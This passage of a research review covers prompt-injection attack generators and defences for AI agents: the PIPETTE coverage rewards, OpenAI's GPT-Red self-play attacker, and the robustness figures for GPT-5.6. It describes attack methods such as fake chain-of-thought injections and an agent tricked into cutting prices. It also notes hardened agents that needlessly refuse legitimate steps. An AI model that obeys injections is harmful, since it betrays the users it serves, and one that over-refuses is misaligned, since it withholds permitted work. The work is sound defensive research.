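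People have also checked some of the labels. For PIAtlas, the first author labelled 300 attacks without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of technique labels agreed with an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. For AutoPI, one author settled the disputed labels on a smaller set of texts, and a single pass by the model scored 0.89 against the result. These checks suggest that the labelling is consistent, but they are weaker evidence that the categories are the right ones, because the people checking had designed the taxonomy.

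The main weakness of a fixed list is that it covers only the techniques its compilers thought of. A dictionary can pick up a technique that nobody has named if it appears often enough in the record. With a fixed list, a model might classify the same attack under the nearest existing heading, and the count would miss it. AutoPI also takes its ideas from the list that later measures its coverage, which gives it an advantage over generators that never saw the list. Damianakis and Psounis partly address this by comparing embeddings of the attacks, which doesn't require the taxonomy. AutoPI did not lead consistently on that measure when they included every scenario, but it did on the scenarios that a standard attack had failed to break.

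If each technique is counted once, a record with one successful example of a technique gets the same credit as a record with hundreds, although one example may teach a model very little. A developer using the record for training would want to know both how many techniques it covers and how evenly its attacks are spread among them.

Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defence on AutoPI's attacks, so their results do not show whether a higher count leads to a more robust agent. They propose to test this by training agents on records from different generators, with the same training budget for each, then attacking them with adaptive methods not used in training.

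## PIPETTE: training an agent on a wider range of attack techniques

He et al. used their coverage score to build an attack record as well as to measure one, then trained agents on the result. In their system, PIPETTE, an attack generator collects injections and earns an extra reward for techniques that its record doesn't yet cover. PIPETTE then trains the agent on that record to resist attacks, while trying to keep it good at ordinary tasks, because the usual ways of training on attacks often make an agent worse at those tasks.

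### Rewarding attacks that add a technique

The generator starts as a copy of the target model and learns by reinforcement learning, like RL-Hammer and PISmith. It writes six candidate injections for each pair of user and attacker tasks. A candidate earns 1 if the target carries out the attacker's task, and it can also earn a coverage reward of up to 1:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = s \times (1 - \text{ES})$$

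Here $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. ES is the explainability score, which is 1 when known techniques fully explain the attack and 0 when they explain none of it. A successful attack with a score of 0.25 gets a coverage reward of 0.75, and any failed attack gets 0. Without the factor $s$, the generator could collect the reward by writing nonsense, which matches no known technique.

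The program compares each reward with its group average, then adds the two results, giving coverage half the weight of success. He and colleagues keep the comparisons separate because the yes/no success reward usually varies more and could otherwise leave the coverage reward with little effect.

Suppose three of the six candidates fail, two succeed with a familiar trick and one succeeds with an entirely new one. If we ignore a small reward for correct formatting and a final rescaling, the new attack gets a weight of +2.12, each success with the familiar trick gets +0.78 and each failure gets −1.22. Training still reinforces the familiar trick, though less strongly than the new one.

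If all six attacks succeed but only one is new, the success rewards are identical and cancel out. The new attack gets +1.12 and the familiar ones get −0.22 each. The coverage reward therefore pushes the generator away from familiar attacks, even ones that always work.

The coverage reward also depends on keeping the dictionary of known techniques up to date. He and colleagues build the first dictionary after 25 of the 250 training steps and rebuild it every 25 steps. If they never rebuilt it, the generator could find a single technique missing from it and earn the full coverage reward by repeating that technique for the rest of the run. After a rebuild, the dictionary includes that technique, so repeating it earns little.

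If each dictionary were built only from the latest attacks, older techniques would drop out, and the generator could return to them and earn the reward again. He and colleagues therefore keep the technique descriptions from earlier rounds and add new ones only from attacks that scored below 0.5. This filter stops thousands of near-duplicates from dominating the dictionary, as may have happened with PISmith's record.

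The filter applies only to the dictionary. Every successful attack goes into the training record, including repeats, so the record can be quite repetitive even if it covers more techniques.

### Three ways to train on the same record

The simplest method is imitation, the supervised fine-tuning that He and colleagues also used on the records from RL-Hammer and PISmith. It reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H'_t)$$

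where $a_t$ is the original model's action at step $t$ in a recorded run without the injection, $H'_t$ is everything the agent has read and done by that step, with the injection included, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the agent gives to the action. The recording covers only one way through the task. If the agent later takes a different step, it has had no practice in getting from there to the end.

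Another method lets the agent attempt the task itself and rewards the outcome. The reward is

$$r_{\text{def}} = u \times (1 - s)$$

where $u$ is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and $s$ is again 1 if the attack succeeded. An agent that ignores the injection but abandons the user's task gets 0, the same as an agent that obeys the attacker. These failures need different corrections, and a single number for the whole run doesn't show which part of it went wrong.

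PIPETTE's method keeps the outcome reward and adds two things. One is a pair of checks that the agent has to write out in its reasoning before it acts:

- whether the last thing it read contains an instruction or an attempt to change the task
- whether each action it plans serves a goal that the user authorised

Under the second check, outside data can supply details for the user's goal but cannot set a new goal. If a user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice, the notice can supply the new amount but can't authorise a payment to someone else.

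He and colleagues teach the agent this format by fine-tuning it on 384 example runs, which they prompt the original model to write. They then train it by reinforcement learning for 200 steps, using tasks of which a quarter contain no injections. A judge model scores whether the agent made both checks at each step, and the average score is an additional reward with half the weight of the outcome reward.

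### A reward for each token

The other addition scores the individual tokens in a run. It relies on the developer knowing exactly which text the agent should ignore, because the developer planted the injection. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced a similar method for teaching models to solve problems, in which a model that has seen the solution teaches the same model without the solution.

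In PIPETTE, the agent first writes its reasoning and actions with no help. The program then adds a safe prefix, which quotes the injection and tells the agent to ignore it, and checks how probable each token would have been with that advice. A well-advised agent would presumably write the tokens that become more probable.

But the prefix also changes the layout of the prompt, which can alter the probabilities for reasons unrelated to safety. He and colleagues therefore use a matching unsafe prefix, which quotes the same injection and tells the agent to obey it. Write $p(y)$ for the probability of a token $y$ without a prefix, and $p_+(y)$ and $p_-(y)$ for its probability with the safe and unsafe prefixes. If the effects of layout and advice simply add up on a logarithmic scale, then

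$$\log p_+(y) = \log p(y) + f(y) + g_+(y)$$

$$\log p_-(y) = \log p(y) + f(y) + g_-(y)$$

where $f$ is the effect of the shared layout and $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the effects of the advice. Subtracting one line from the other removes both $p$ and $f$:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y) = \log \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} = g_+(y) - g_-(y)$$

In practice the layout effects won't match exactly, so the subtraction reduces the problem without eliminating it.

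The program subtracts the batch average, $b$, from this reward, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the weight for the whole run:

$$A_{\text{tok}}(y) = A_{\text{run}} + 0.1 \times \text{clip}\big(r_{\text{tok}}(y) - b,\ -2,\ 2\big)$$

Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an injected instruction to forward a file. In one run, the agent sends the reply and forwards the file. The probabilities below are invented, and $b$ is 0.2.

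| Token | Told to ignore | Told to obey | Token reward | After centring and limiting | Added to the run's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reply" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 | 1.19 | +0.12 |
| "forward" | 0.02 | 0.50 | −3.22 | −2.00 | −0.20 |

The agent obeyed the attacker, so its outcome reward is 0. If the weight for the whole run is −0.80, "reply" gets a weight of −0.68 and "forward" gets −1.00. Training discourages both tokens, but "forward" more. If all the runs in the group earned the same rewards, the run's weight would be zero, and training would encourage "reply" and discourage "forward". The token reward shifts a weight by at most 0.2, so it matters most when the runs in a group earn similar rewards.

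The unsafe prefix matters for tokens such as the one that ends the agent's reasoning. If both prefixes raised that token's probability from 0.05 to 0.30, comparing the safe prefix with no prefix would give it a reward of 1.79, and the agent might learn to stop thinking early. Comparing the two prefixes with each other would give the token a reward of 0.

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) also scores individual tokens, but its teacher is the original model reading the same input with the injection removed, so the teacher cannot obey the injection. But the agent learns to reason as though there had been no injection, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this could make attacks harder to detect for a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. PIPETTE's first check trains the agent to point out the injection.

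### What hardening costs on ordinary tasks

He and colleagues measured benign utility on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, with no attack present. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the number in brackets.

| Attack record | Training method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (original model) | 61.86% (60) | 40.21% (39) |
| RL-Hammer | Imitation | 49.48% (48) | 15.46% (15) |
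| RL-Hammer | Outcome reward | 54.64% (53) | 29.90% (29) |
| PISmith | Imitation | 53.61% (52) | 16.49% (16) |
| PISmith | Outcome reward | 60.82% (59) | 25.77% (25) |
| PIPETTE | Imitation | 58.76% (57) | 29.90% (29) |
| PIPETTE | Outcome reward | 59.79% (58) | 35.05% (34) |
| PIPETTE | PIPETTE's method | 64.95% (63) | 41.24% (40) |

Llama-8B lost more than half of the tasks it could originally do after imitation training on the older records. The outcome reward did less damage than imitation on every record. Only PIPETTE's method caused no loss on either model, though its gains of three tasks on one model and one on the other are too small to count as improvements. On the same record, it beat the outcome reward by five tasks on Qwen3-4B and six on Llama-8B.

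Some of these losses may come from the agent learning to distrust all directions in tool outputs. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user authorises a password change and the agent needs a verification code that it can retrieve with its tools. The original model fetches the code and finishes, but a hardened model stops and asks the user for it, despite instructions to complete the task alone. The paper points out that training keeps penalising the model for following directions in tool outputs and rarely rewards it for following legitimate ones, so distrusting all of them is an easy shortcut. PIPETTE's second check may help, since fetching the code serves the user's goal.

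They also found that imitation changes a model's predictions more generally. On 500 ordinary questions without tools, it shifted word-by-word predictions 44 times as far from the original model's as their own method did, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Their method trains the model to match the original's predictions directly, with and without injections. They don't claim to have shown that the shift causes the drop in utility.

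Meta-SecAlign, one of the defences that He and colleagues compare with PIPETTE, grew out of a similar problem. It trains a model to prefer answering the user over answering the injection. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version, SecAlign, always placed the training injections at the end of the data. Models learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which in an agent's prompt was often the user's request. With injections only at the end, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks, often failing because it returned nothing. With about half of the injections moved to the beginning, it completed 84.5%.

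Utility figures from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. He and colleagues measured 61.86% for the undefended Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, while Chen and colleagues measured 43.3%, a gap larger than most of the training effects in the table. In SecOPD's own tests, the larger Qwen3.6-27B lost two AgentDojo tasks after training, falling from 92.8% to 90.7%. When He and colleagues tested the released SecOPD model, it lost nine, falling from 93.81% to 84.54%. PIPETTE lost one task on the same model in their tests, but He and colleagues know their own system's set-up best, so the difference between PIPETTE and SecOPD could well be smaller in a neutral comparison.

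SecOPD's tests support the idea that outcome rewards can hurt a larger model's performance. Training Qwen3.6-27B with a single reward for each response lowered its AgentDojo score from 92.8% to 82.5%. That reward depended only on whether the response followed the injection and gave no credit for doing what the user asked, so it was cruder than the outcome reward in PIPETTE's comparison.

### How the agents held up under attack

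To test the record separately from the new training method, He and colleagues trained agents on PIPETTE's record by imitation and with the outcome reward. These agents faced the same three attacks on the same 40 task pairs as the agents trained on the other two records. The worst-case ASR with the outcome reward was 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama-8B, compared with 2.5% and 5.0% with imitation.

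All four figures are lower than those for the other two records. Across the four settings, agents trained on PIPETTE's record lost 15 of 160 trials, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer's and 43 for PISmith's. The gap between 15 and 33 is about 2.8 standard errors, assuming independent trials. The pattern is also much more consistent than the one between RL-Hammer and PISmith.

Imitation looks best by this measure, but it also hurt the agents' performance on ordinary tasks the most. On Llama-8B, the imitation-trained agent completed only 29 of the 97 clean tasks. An agent that often stops early gives an attacker fewer opportunities, so part of its low ASR may be due to lost ability.

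He et al. tested the full system, with PIPETTE's record and its training method, against TAP and the genetic search on three models. They compared it with Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD and OpenAI's existing training of GPT-OSS-20B to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. The table gives ASR on the 40 pairs, so each pair accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
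|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's built-in training | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, the genetic search broke 37 of the 40 pairs before hardening and 4 afterwards, a drop far too large to be chance. PIPETTE's lead over SecOPD, with 2 pairs broken instead of 12, is also fairly solid at about 2.9 standard errors. Its lead over Meta-SecAlign, with 1 pair broken instead of 5, could be luck.

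However, PIPETTE's training was closer to the test than its rivals' was. The comparison used the released versions of Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, whose developers had trained them on general instruction-following text with simple injections added. PIPETTE's agents trained on tool-using tasks from AgentDyn, which extends the benchmark used in the test. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from practice on agent tasks rather than from a better choice of attacks or rewards.

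SecOPD's results also depend heavily on the attacker. In its developers' main test, PISmith had ten attempts at each of 1,024 text tasks and succeeded on 9.0% of them against SecOPD, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign on the same base model. The genetic search had up to 248 attempts at each agent task and succeeded on 30% of them against SecOPD.

Relying on a small model to write the injections was not the only limit on PIPETTE's attackers. The searches also used their standard public prompts, which contained nothing about how PIPETTE works, though they could see the agent's tool calls and the results. He and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker will know the defence, so this test is easier than their threat model calls for. An attacker who knew about the second check would presumably try to disguise the injected task as part of what the user had authorised.

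PIPETTE also somewhat reduces utility under attack. On Qwen3.6-27B, the undefended agent completed the user's task in 97.5% of cases under both TAP and the genetic search. PIPETTE's agent completed it in 87.5% of cases under TAP and 90.0% under the genetic search, compared with 95.0% and 92.5% for SecOPD. SecOPD's higher figures include runs in which the attack also worked.

### Fixed attacks and the parts of the method

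Against five static attacks on AgentDojo, PIPETTE reduced average ASR from 33.29% to 0.48% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.48% to 0.43% on Llama-8B. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the averages were 0.70% and 0.50%. These attacks are a poor way to compare trained defences. On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD averaged 0.52% on AgentDojo and PIPETTE 0.48%, although the genetic search succeeded against SecOPD six times as often as against PIPETTE.

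The static tests are more useful for comparing PIPETTE with defences that leave the model unchanged, because they show what happens to the user's task. On Qwen3-4B, two of these defences blocked ChatInject slightly better than PIPETTE did:

| Defence | ChatInject ASR | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% |
| CaMeL | 0.95% | 33.81% |
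| PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% |

In this test, the system discarded any tool output that the PromptGuard classifier flagged, including any information the agent needed. CaMeL has one model plan the task from the user's request alone, while another model with no tools reads the untrusted data. The data therefore can't trigger new actions, but the agent is less able to adjust its plan to what it finds. PIPETTE's agent reads everything, so it can use the harmless text around the injection.

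He and colleagues also removed parts of the training method on Qwen3-4B. The figures for attacked tasks again come from ChatInject.

| Training on PIPETTE's record | ASR | User's task completed under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the reasoning checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the checks and the token reward | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

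The reasoning checks account for most of the improvement under attack, letting the agent complete 48 more of the 420 attacked tasks. The token reward added 5. It helped proportionally more on clean tasks, where it added 4 out of 97. Four tasks is little evidence for a rather elaborate reward, and the test doesn't include a version with the token reward but no checks.

It also uses only a static attack, which can be misleading. The agent trained with the outcome reward alone had an ASR of only 3.57% here, but a worst-case ASR of 20.0% on the 40 harder pairs. He and colleagues don't report results for TAP or the genetic search against the fully trained Qwen3-4B, so it is unclear how much the checks and the token reward help this model against an attacker who keeps trying.

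Writing out the checks adds little overhead when the agent is in use. Depending on the setting, the trained Qwen3-4B used between 28% fewer and 16% more tokens on clean tasks than the original model, and took at most 0.62 seconds longer per run.

### Coverage, size or stronger attacks

PIPETTE's record led to more resistant agents than the other two, but it was also the largest.

| Target | Generator | Task pairs broken, out of 560 | Attacks stored |
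|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 187 | 4,282 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 385 | 7,132 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 395 | 8,299 |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 141 | 1,671 |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 153 | 1,783 |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 230 | 2,112 |

On Qwen3-4B, the size of PIPETTE's record is a weak explanation for its better results. The record had 16% more attacks than PISmith's and covered only ten more task pairs, yet training on it with the outcome reward gave a worst-case ASR of 20.0%, compared with 47.5% for PISmith's. PISmith's record was also much larger than RL-Hammer's but gave no clear benefit. On Llama-8B, however, PIPETTE's record covered 1.5 times as many task pairs as PISmith's, so an agent trained on it practised resisting attacks in a wider range of situations. That might help even if the techniques were the same.

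The ablation covers only the hardening half of PIPETTE, so it can't settle the matter. It would help to rerun the generator without the coverage reward, if He and colleagues then matched the two records for size and tasks. Using PIPETTE's training method on RL-Hammer's record would also show how much of the full system's success depends on PIPETTE's own record.

Another recent defence, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), did well by focusing on the strength of its training attacks. It searches for injections during training and uses the strongest of up to 240 candidates. It also changes Meta-SecAlign's loss, which keeps the hardened model close to the original model's behaviour on attacked inputs, where that behaviour is unsafe. SecPO keeps it close to the original's behaviour on clean inputs instead. On Qwen3.6-27B, a search with 800 attempts per AgentDojo task succeeded 8.8% of the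 time against SecPO, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and the paper reports no noticeable loss of benign utility. The result is not directly comparable with PIPETTE's 5.0%, because the attackers and budgets differ, but it suggests that developers may be able to get a robust agent without explicitly rewarding new techniques.

He and colleagues tested only open models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether PIPETTE would add much to a commercial agent that already has several defences. They also ran the process only once. PIPETTE's generator attacks only the original model, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear during hardening. A second round might be difficult to start, because the generator learns from successful attacks and very few would succeed against the hardened agent.

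## GPT-Red: attacks from a trained attacker used to train GPT-5.6

Unlike PIPETTE's method, the one OpenAI published in July 2026 trains an attacker and its targets together, so that both keep facing stronger opponents. OpenAI then used the attacker, GPT-Red, to write training attacks for GPT-5.6, a family of three commercial models. Sol is the most capable, while Terra and Luna are cheaper to run.

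Most of GPT-Red's attacks are prompt injections, which OpenAI divides into direct and indirect. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions that outrank their own, such as a developer's rule that a chatbot must never reveal a PIN. OpenAI's most impressive results are for direct injections, but indirect injections are the bigger concern for agents.

### How self-play works

In self-play, models learn by competing with each other. OpenAI starts with reasoning models in the roles of attacker and defender (the target model) and repeats these steps:

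1. A program picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email that the agent will read.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as stealing a password. It usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text of the email.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it. It then submits a final version.
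4. Programs and judge models check that the attack follows the rules.
5. The defender carries on with its task with the final attack in place, and training updates both models according to their rewards.

RL-Hammer and PISmith receive feedback only on whether a finished injection worked. GPT-Red can experiment before it commits to an injection, and it can write code that tests many variants at once. In one example, it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range.

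The attacker earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. For an indirect injection, the defender earns a reward if it ignores the injected instruction and completes the user's task. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a market report in which the attacker has hidden an instruction to send a password elsewhere. If the defender writes the summary and ignores the instruction, only the defender is rewarded. If it sends the password, only the attacker is rewarded. If it notices the attack and gives up on the summary, neither is rewarded, so the defender gains nothing by refusing every task and the attacker has to do more than confuse it.

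Jailbreaks get a graded score for how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. OpenAI rejects attacks in which the prompt already contains the harmful content and the model only has to translate it, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

The validity check matters because an attacker in a simulation can easily cheat. An invalid attack gets no reward, even if it works. GPT-Red is allowed to change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not files such as the one that holds a user's standing instructions for the agent.

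When the defenders learn to resist a trick, the attacker's success rate falls until the attacker finds another. OpenAI saw a series of these dips during training. Self-play probably also eases the problem that plain GRPO had with defended models in the RL-Hammer experiments, because the defenders become harder to attack only gradually.

OpenAI lists an earlier paper, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), among the work most similar to its own. OpenAI says its own work differs mainly in scale, with many more kinds of task and target.

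### Keeping the attacks varied

Unlike PIPETTE's generator, GPT-Red has no separate reward for new techniques. OpenAI relies mainly on a variety of opponents to keep the attacks diverse. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against defenders that did not learn were also more likely to do this, and they did worse against models they had not trained against. When several defenders resist different attacks, one technique does not work on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each model for its particular weakness.

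To check this, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then took the attacks that had beaten each model and tried them on the other eight. They often failed, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to its target. But attacks that use the same technique can still fail to transfer because of small differences in wording. OpenAI otherwise relies on reading the attacks, which it describes as strongly diverse. Counting the techniques, as Damianakis and Psounis did, would be more convincing.

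OpenAI converted much of its ordinary training material into attack scenarios that cover web browsing, email and calendars, programming, and general tool use. In some scenarios, GPT-Red has to put the injection into an image, such as a receipt or a banner advertisement. If it replaces an image the agent needs, the new image must keep the facts required for the task.

Smaller experiments support some of these choices. They used direct injections from IH-Challenge, a set of tasks in which an attacker tries to make a model break its higher-ranking instructions. With the same number of queries, an attacker that could learn from each attempt succeeded more often than one making independent attempts. OpenAI also compared defenders trained against three attackers: a model with fixed weights, the same kind of model that could also test its attacks, and an attacker trained through self-play. Training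 against the self-play attacker produced the defender that was most robust to held-out direct injections. Later versions of that attacker were also more effective against nearly every version of the defender, so it had not lost its earlier skills as it learned new attacks.

These experiments used a smaller GPT-5 model and no agent tasks, so they say little about how much self-play helps with indirect injections.

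### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The run used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls this the largest safety training run ever documented for a language model, but gives no absolute figure for the computing power.

The defenders in that self-play run served mainly to train GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 was not one of them. Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI had it generate injections and added them to the reinforcement learning GPT-5.6 was already undergoing for other skills. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because a model trained to break other models would be useful to criminals.

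OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which an agent edits files and runs programs.

OpenAI does not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, which would be the most useful comparison. Some of the improvement over older models may therefore come from better reasoning or other safety training. The older models are also an imperfect baseline because OpenAI had already been using attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, since GPT-5.2 according to the paper or since GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's accompanying post.

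### How strong the attacker is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on GPT-5.1, a model GPT-Red apparently had not trained against. The scenarios came from the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* and differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

Part of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from the chance to test attacks on the target rather than from greater skill. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could try attacks first. GPT-Red did better still with the same access, so its training also contributed to the gap.

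The rules may have differed as well. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* explains that an attack in the original competition counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-Red's attacks had to meet this condition. It acknowledges that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

GPT-Red also did well outside the competition scenarios. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, it kept finding attacks after GPT-5.5, using the same tools, had stalled on the harder tasks. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another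 customer's order. Attacks that work in a simulation can work on a live product, at least when the simulation is a close copy.

### What GPT-5.6 had not seen

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 differ a great deal in how new the attacks are.

| Test | What was held out of training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | No sign that the technique was held out | 4.1% succeed, down from 94.8% on GPT-5.1 |
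| GPT-Red's strongest recorded attacks, new datasets and agentic coding | The stronger half of the attacks, or the tasks | The model resists over 50% in each test and 89% in the best |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | The attacks | None succeed |
| New direct injections by GPT-Red | The task environments | 0.05% of attempts succeed |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red | The scenarios | 3.77% of attempts succeed |

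A fake chain-of-thought attack imitates the target's private reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own. An early version of GPT-Red found this family of attacks, and OpenAI collected the test attacks from an attacker specialised in them. The fall from about 95% to 4.1% is large, but it is a level 1 or level 2 result because GPT-5.6 had probably trained on attacks of the same kind. OpenAI's post gives the less precise figure of "below 10%".

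In the hardest of these tests, shown in the second row, nearly half of the attacks still worked. This is the worst result in the table, and the post leaves it out. The rate for typical attacks would be lower, because these were chosen for having worked before and OpenAI says that grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. Still, this looks like the hardest level 2 test in the paper. OpenAI describes it as holding out "classes" of attack, but it selected them by strength, dataset and domain, and there is no sign that it held out a whole technique, so there is little evidence about level 3.

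The human attacks come closer to level 3, since people wrote them without GPT-Red. But they are static attacks from 2025, and OpenAI only replayed them. The one apparent success in the replay was a grading error.

In the last two tests, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly and could revise its attempts, so both tests are level 4. But GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do better. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* describes the higher figure as about 3.8% of "stronger" injections. That figure matches OpenAI's result for indirect injections, so the difference between 0.05% and 3.8% seems to come from how the attack reaches the model as well as how strong it is.

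Neither figure is comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios rather than attempts. OpenAI's averages include all of GPT-Red's attempts, so they may reflect how long the attacker needs to search more than whether it eventually succeeds.

OpenAI also reports that, on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI does not name the earlier model or give the failure rates in the post, so the drop could be from 30% to 5% or from 0.3% to 0.05%.

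GPT-Red had relatively little training on jailbreaks, so there is less to report on them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) found that Sol resisted adaptive jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI called these results provisional, but they give no sign that training on injections made Sol harder to jailbreak.

OpenAI also gives no figures for benign utility. It says in its post that the hardened model kept its normal abilities and did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. The defenders' reward would encourage this, since they had to finish the task, but readers cannot check the claim as they can for PIPETTE.

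### What happens after a thousand attempts

A failure rate of 0.05% means one success in 2,000 attempts, and attackers can automate their attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.0005$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives

$$P = 1 - 0.9995^{1000} \approx 39\%$$

At 3.77% per attempt, 18 attempts would be enough for a roughly even chance.

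Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed on one scenario in 2,000 and never on the rest. The average success rate would still be 0.05%, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would be only 0.05%, because repeating an attack would not change the result. Such variation can only make the probability lower than the formula gives.

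Figures for another model show how large the effect can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The formula was fairly close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, presumably because the model could reliably resist the remaining attacks.

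An attacker who studies each failure should do better on the next attempt, as OpenAI found when it compared sequential attempts with independent ones. Attackers can also reuse an attack that works. Someone who needs 2,000 attempts to find a successful injection could then plant it on a web page that thousands of agents read, and the original 0.05% success rate would not apply to those agents. A developer would want to know how many scenarios an attacker can break within a given budget and how reliably a successful attack works when repeated.

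### Tests beyond GPT-Red

Results from other attackers are much less favourable. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for attacks allowed up to 15 attempts. The table shows these alongside OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red's indirect injections, reported for all three models in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

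| Model | GPT-Red's indirect injections, success per attempt | Schneier's figures, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5 in the second test. GPT-5.5 had already learned from an earlier version of GPT-Red, so the result doesn't show that training on the attacker's attacks is useless. But the move to the full GPT-Red seems to have added very little against these particular attacks. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in only 2.0% of cases, so at least one current model can pass the test.

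The order of the three GPT-5.6 models is also reversed. Luna resisted GPT-Red slightly better than Sol but was more than twice as vulnerable in the other test. This may be because all three learned to recognise GPT-Red's style of attack, whereas resisting unfamiliar attacks depends more on general ability. The differences in OpenAI's test are under one percentage point, too small for the order alone to mean much, but the gap between 20.0% and 43.9% in the other test is harder to dismiss.

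Sol's rate on a single attempt was 3.1%, close to OpenAI's 3.77%. If attempts were independent, about 38% of attacks would have succeeded at least once in 15 attempts. The observed figure was 20.0%, so here too some attacks seem to have had little chance of succeeding however often they were repeated.

OpenAI used a larger version of the same kind of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for Sol, which reduces the failure rate to about one-eighteenth. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

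Gray Swan provided an outside check with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. This is good evidence of progress on attacks that did not come from GPT-Red, but the rate fell by a factor of three, compared with eighteen in OpenAI's single-attempt figures. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's figures would correspond to 44% and 3% within 15 attempts, still a much larger improvement than Gray Swan found.

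Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the improvement may not all come from training. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the 2025 collection, but the 27.0% for Sol means that more than a quarter of newer attacks succeeded when attackers had several attempts.

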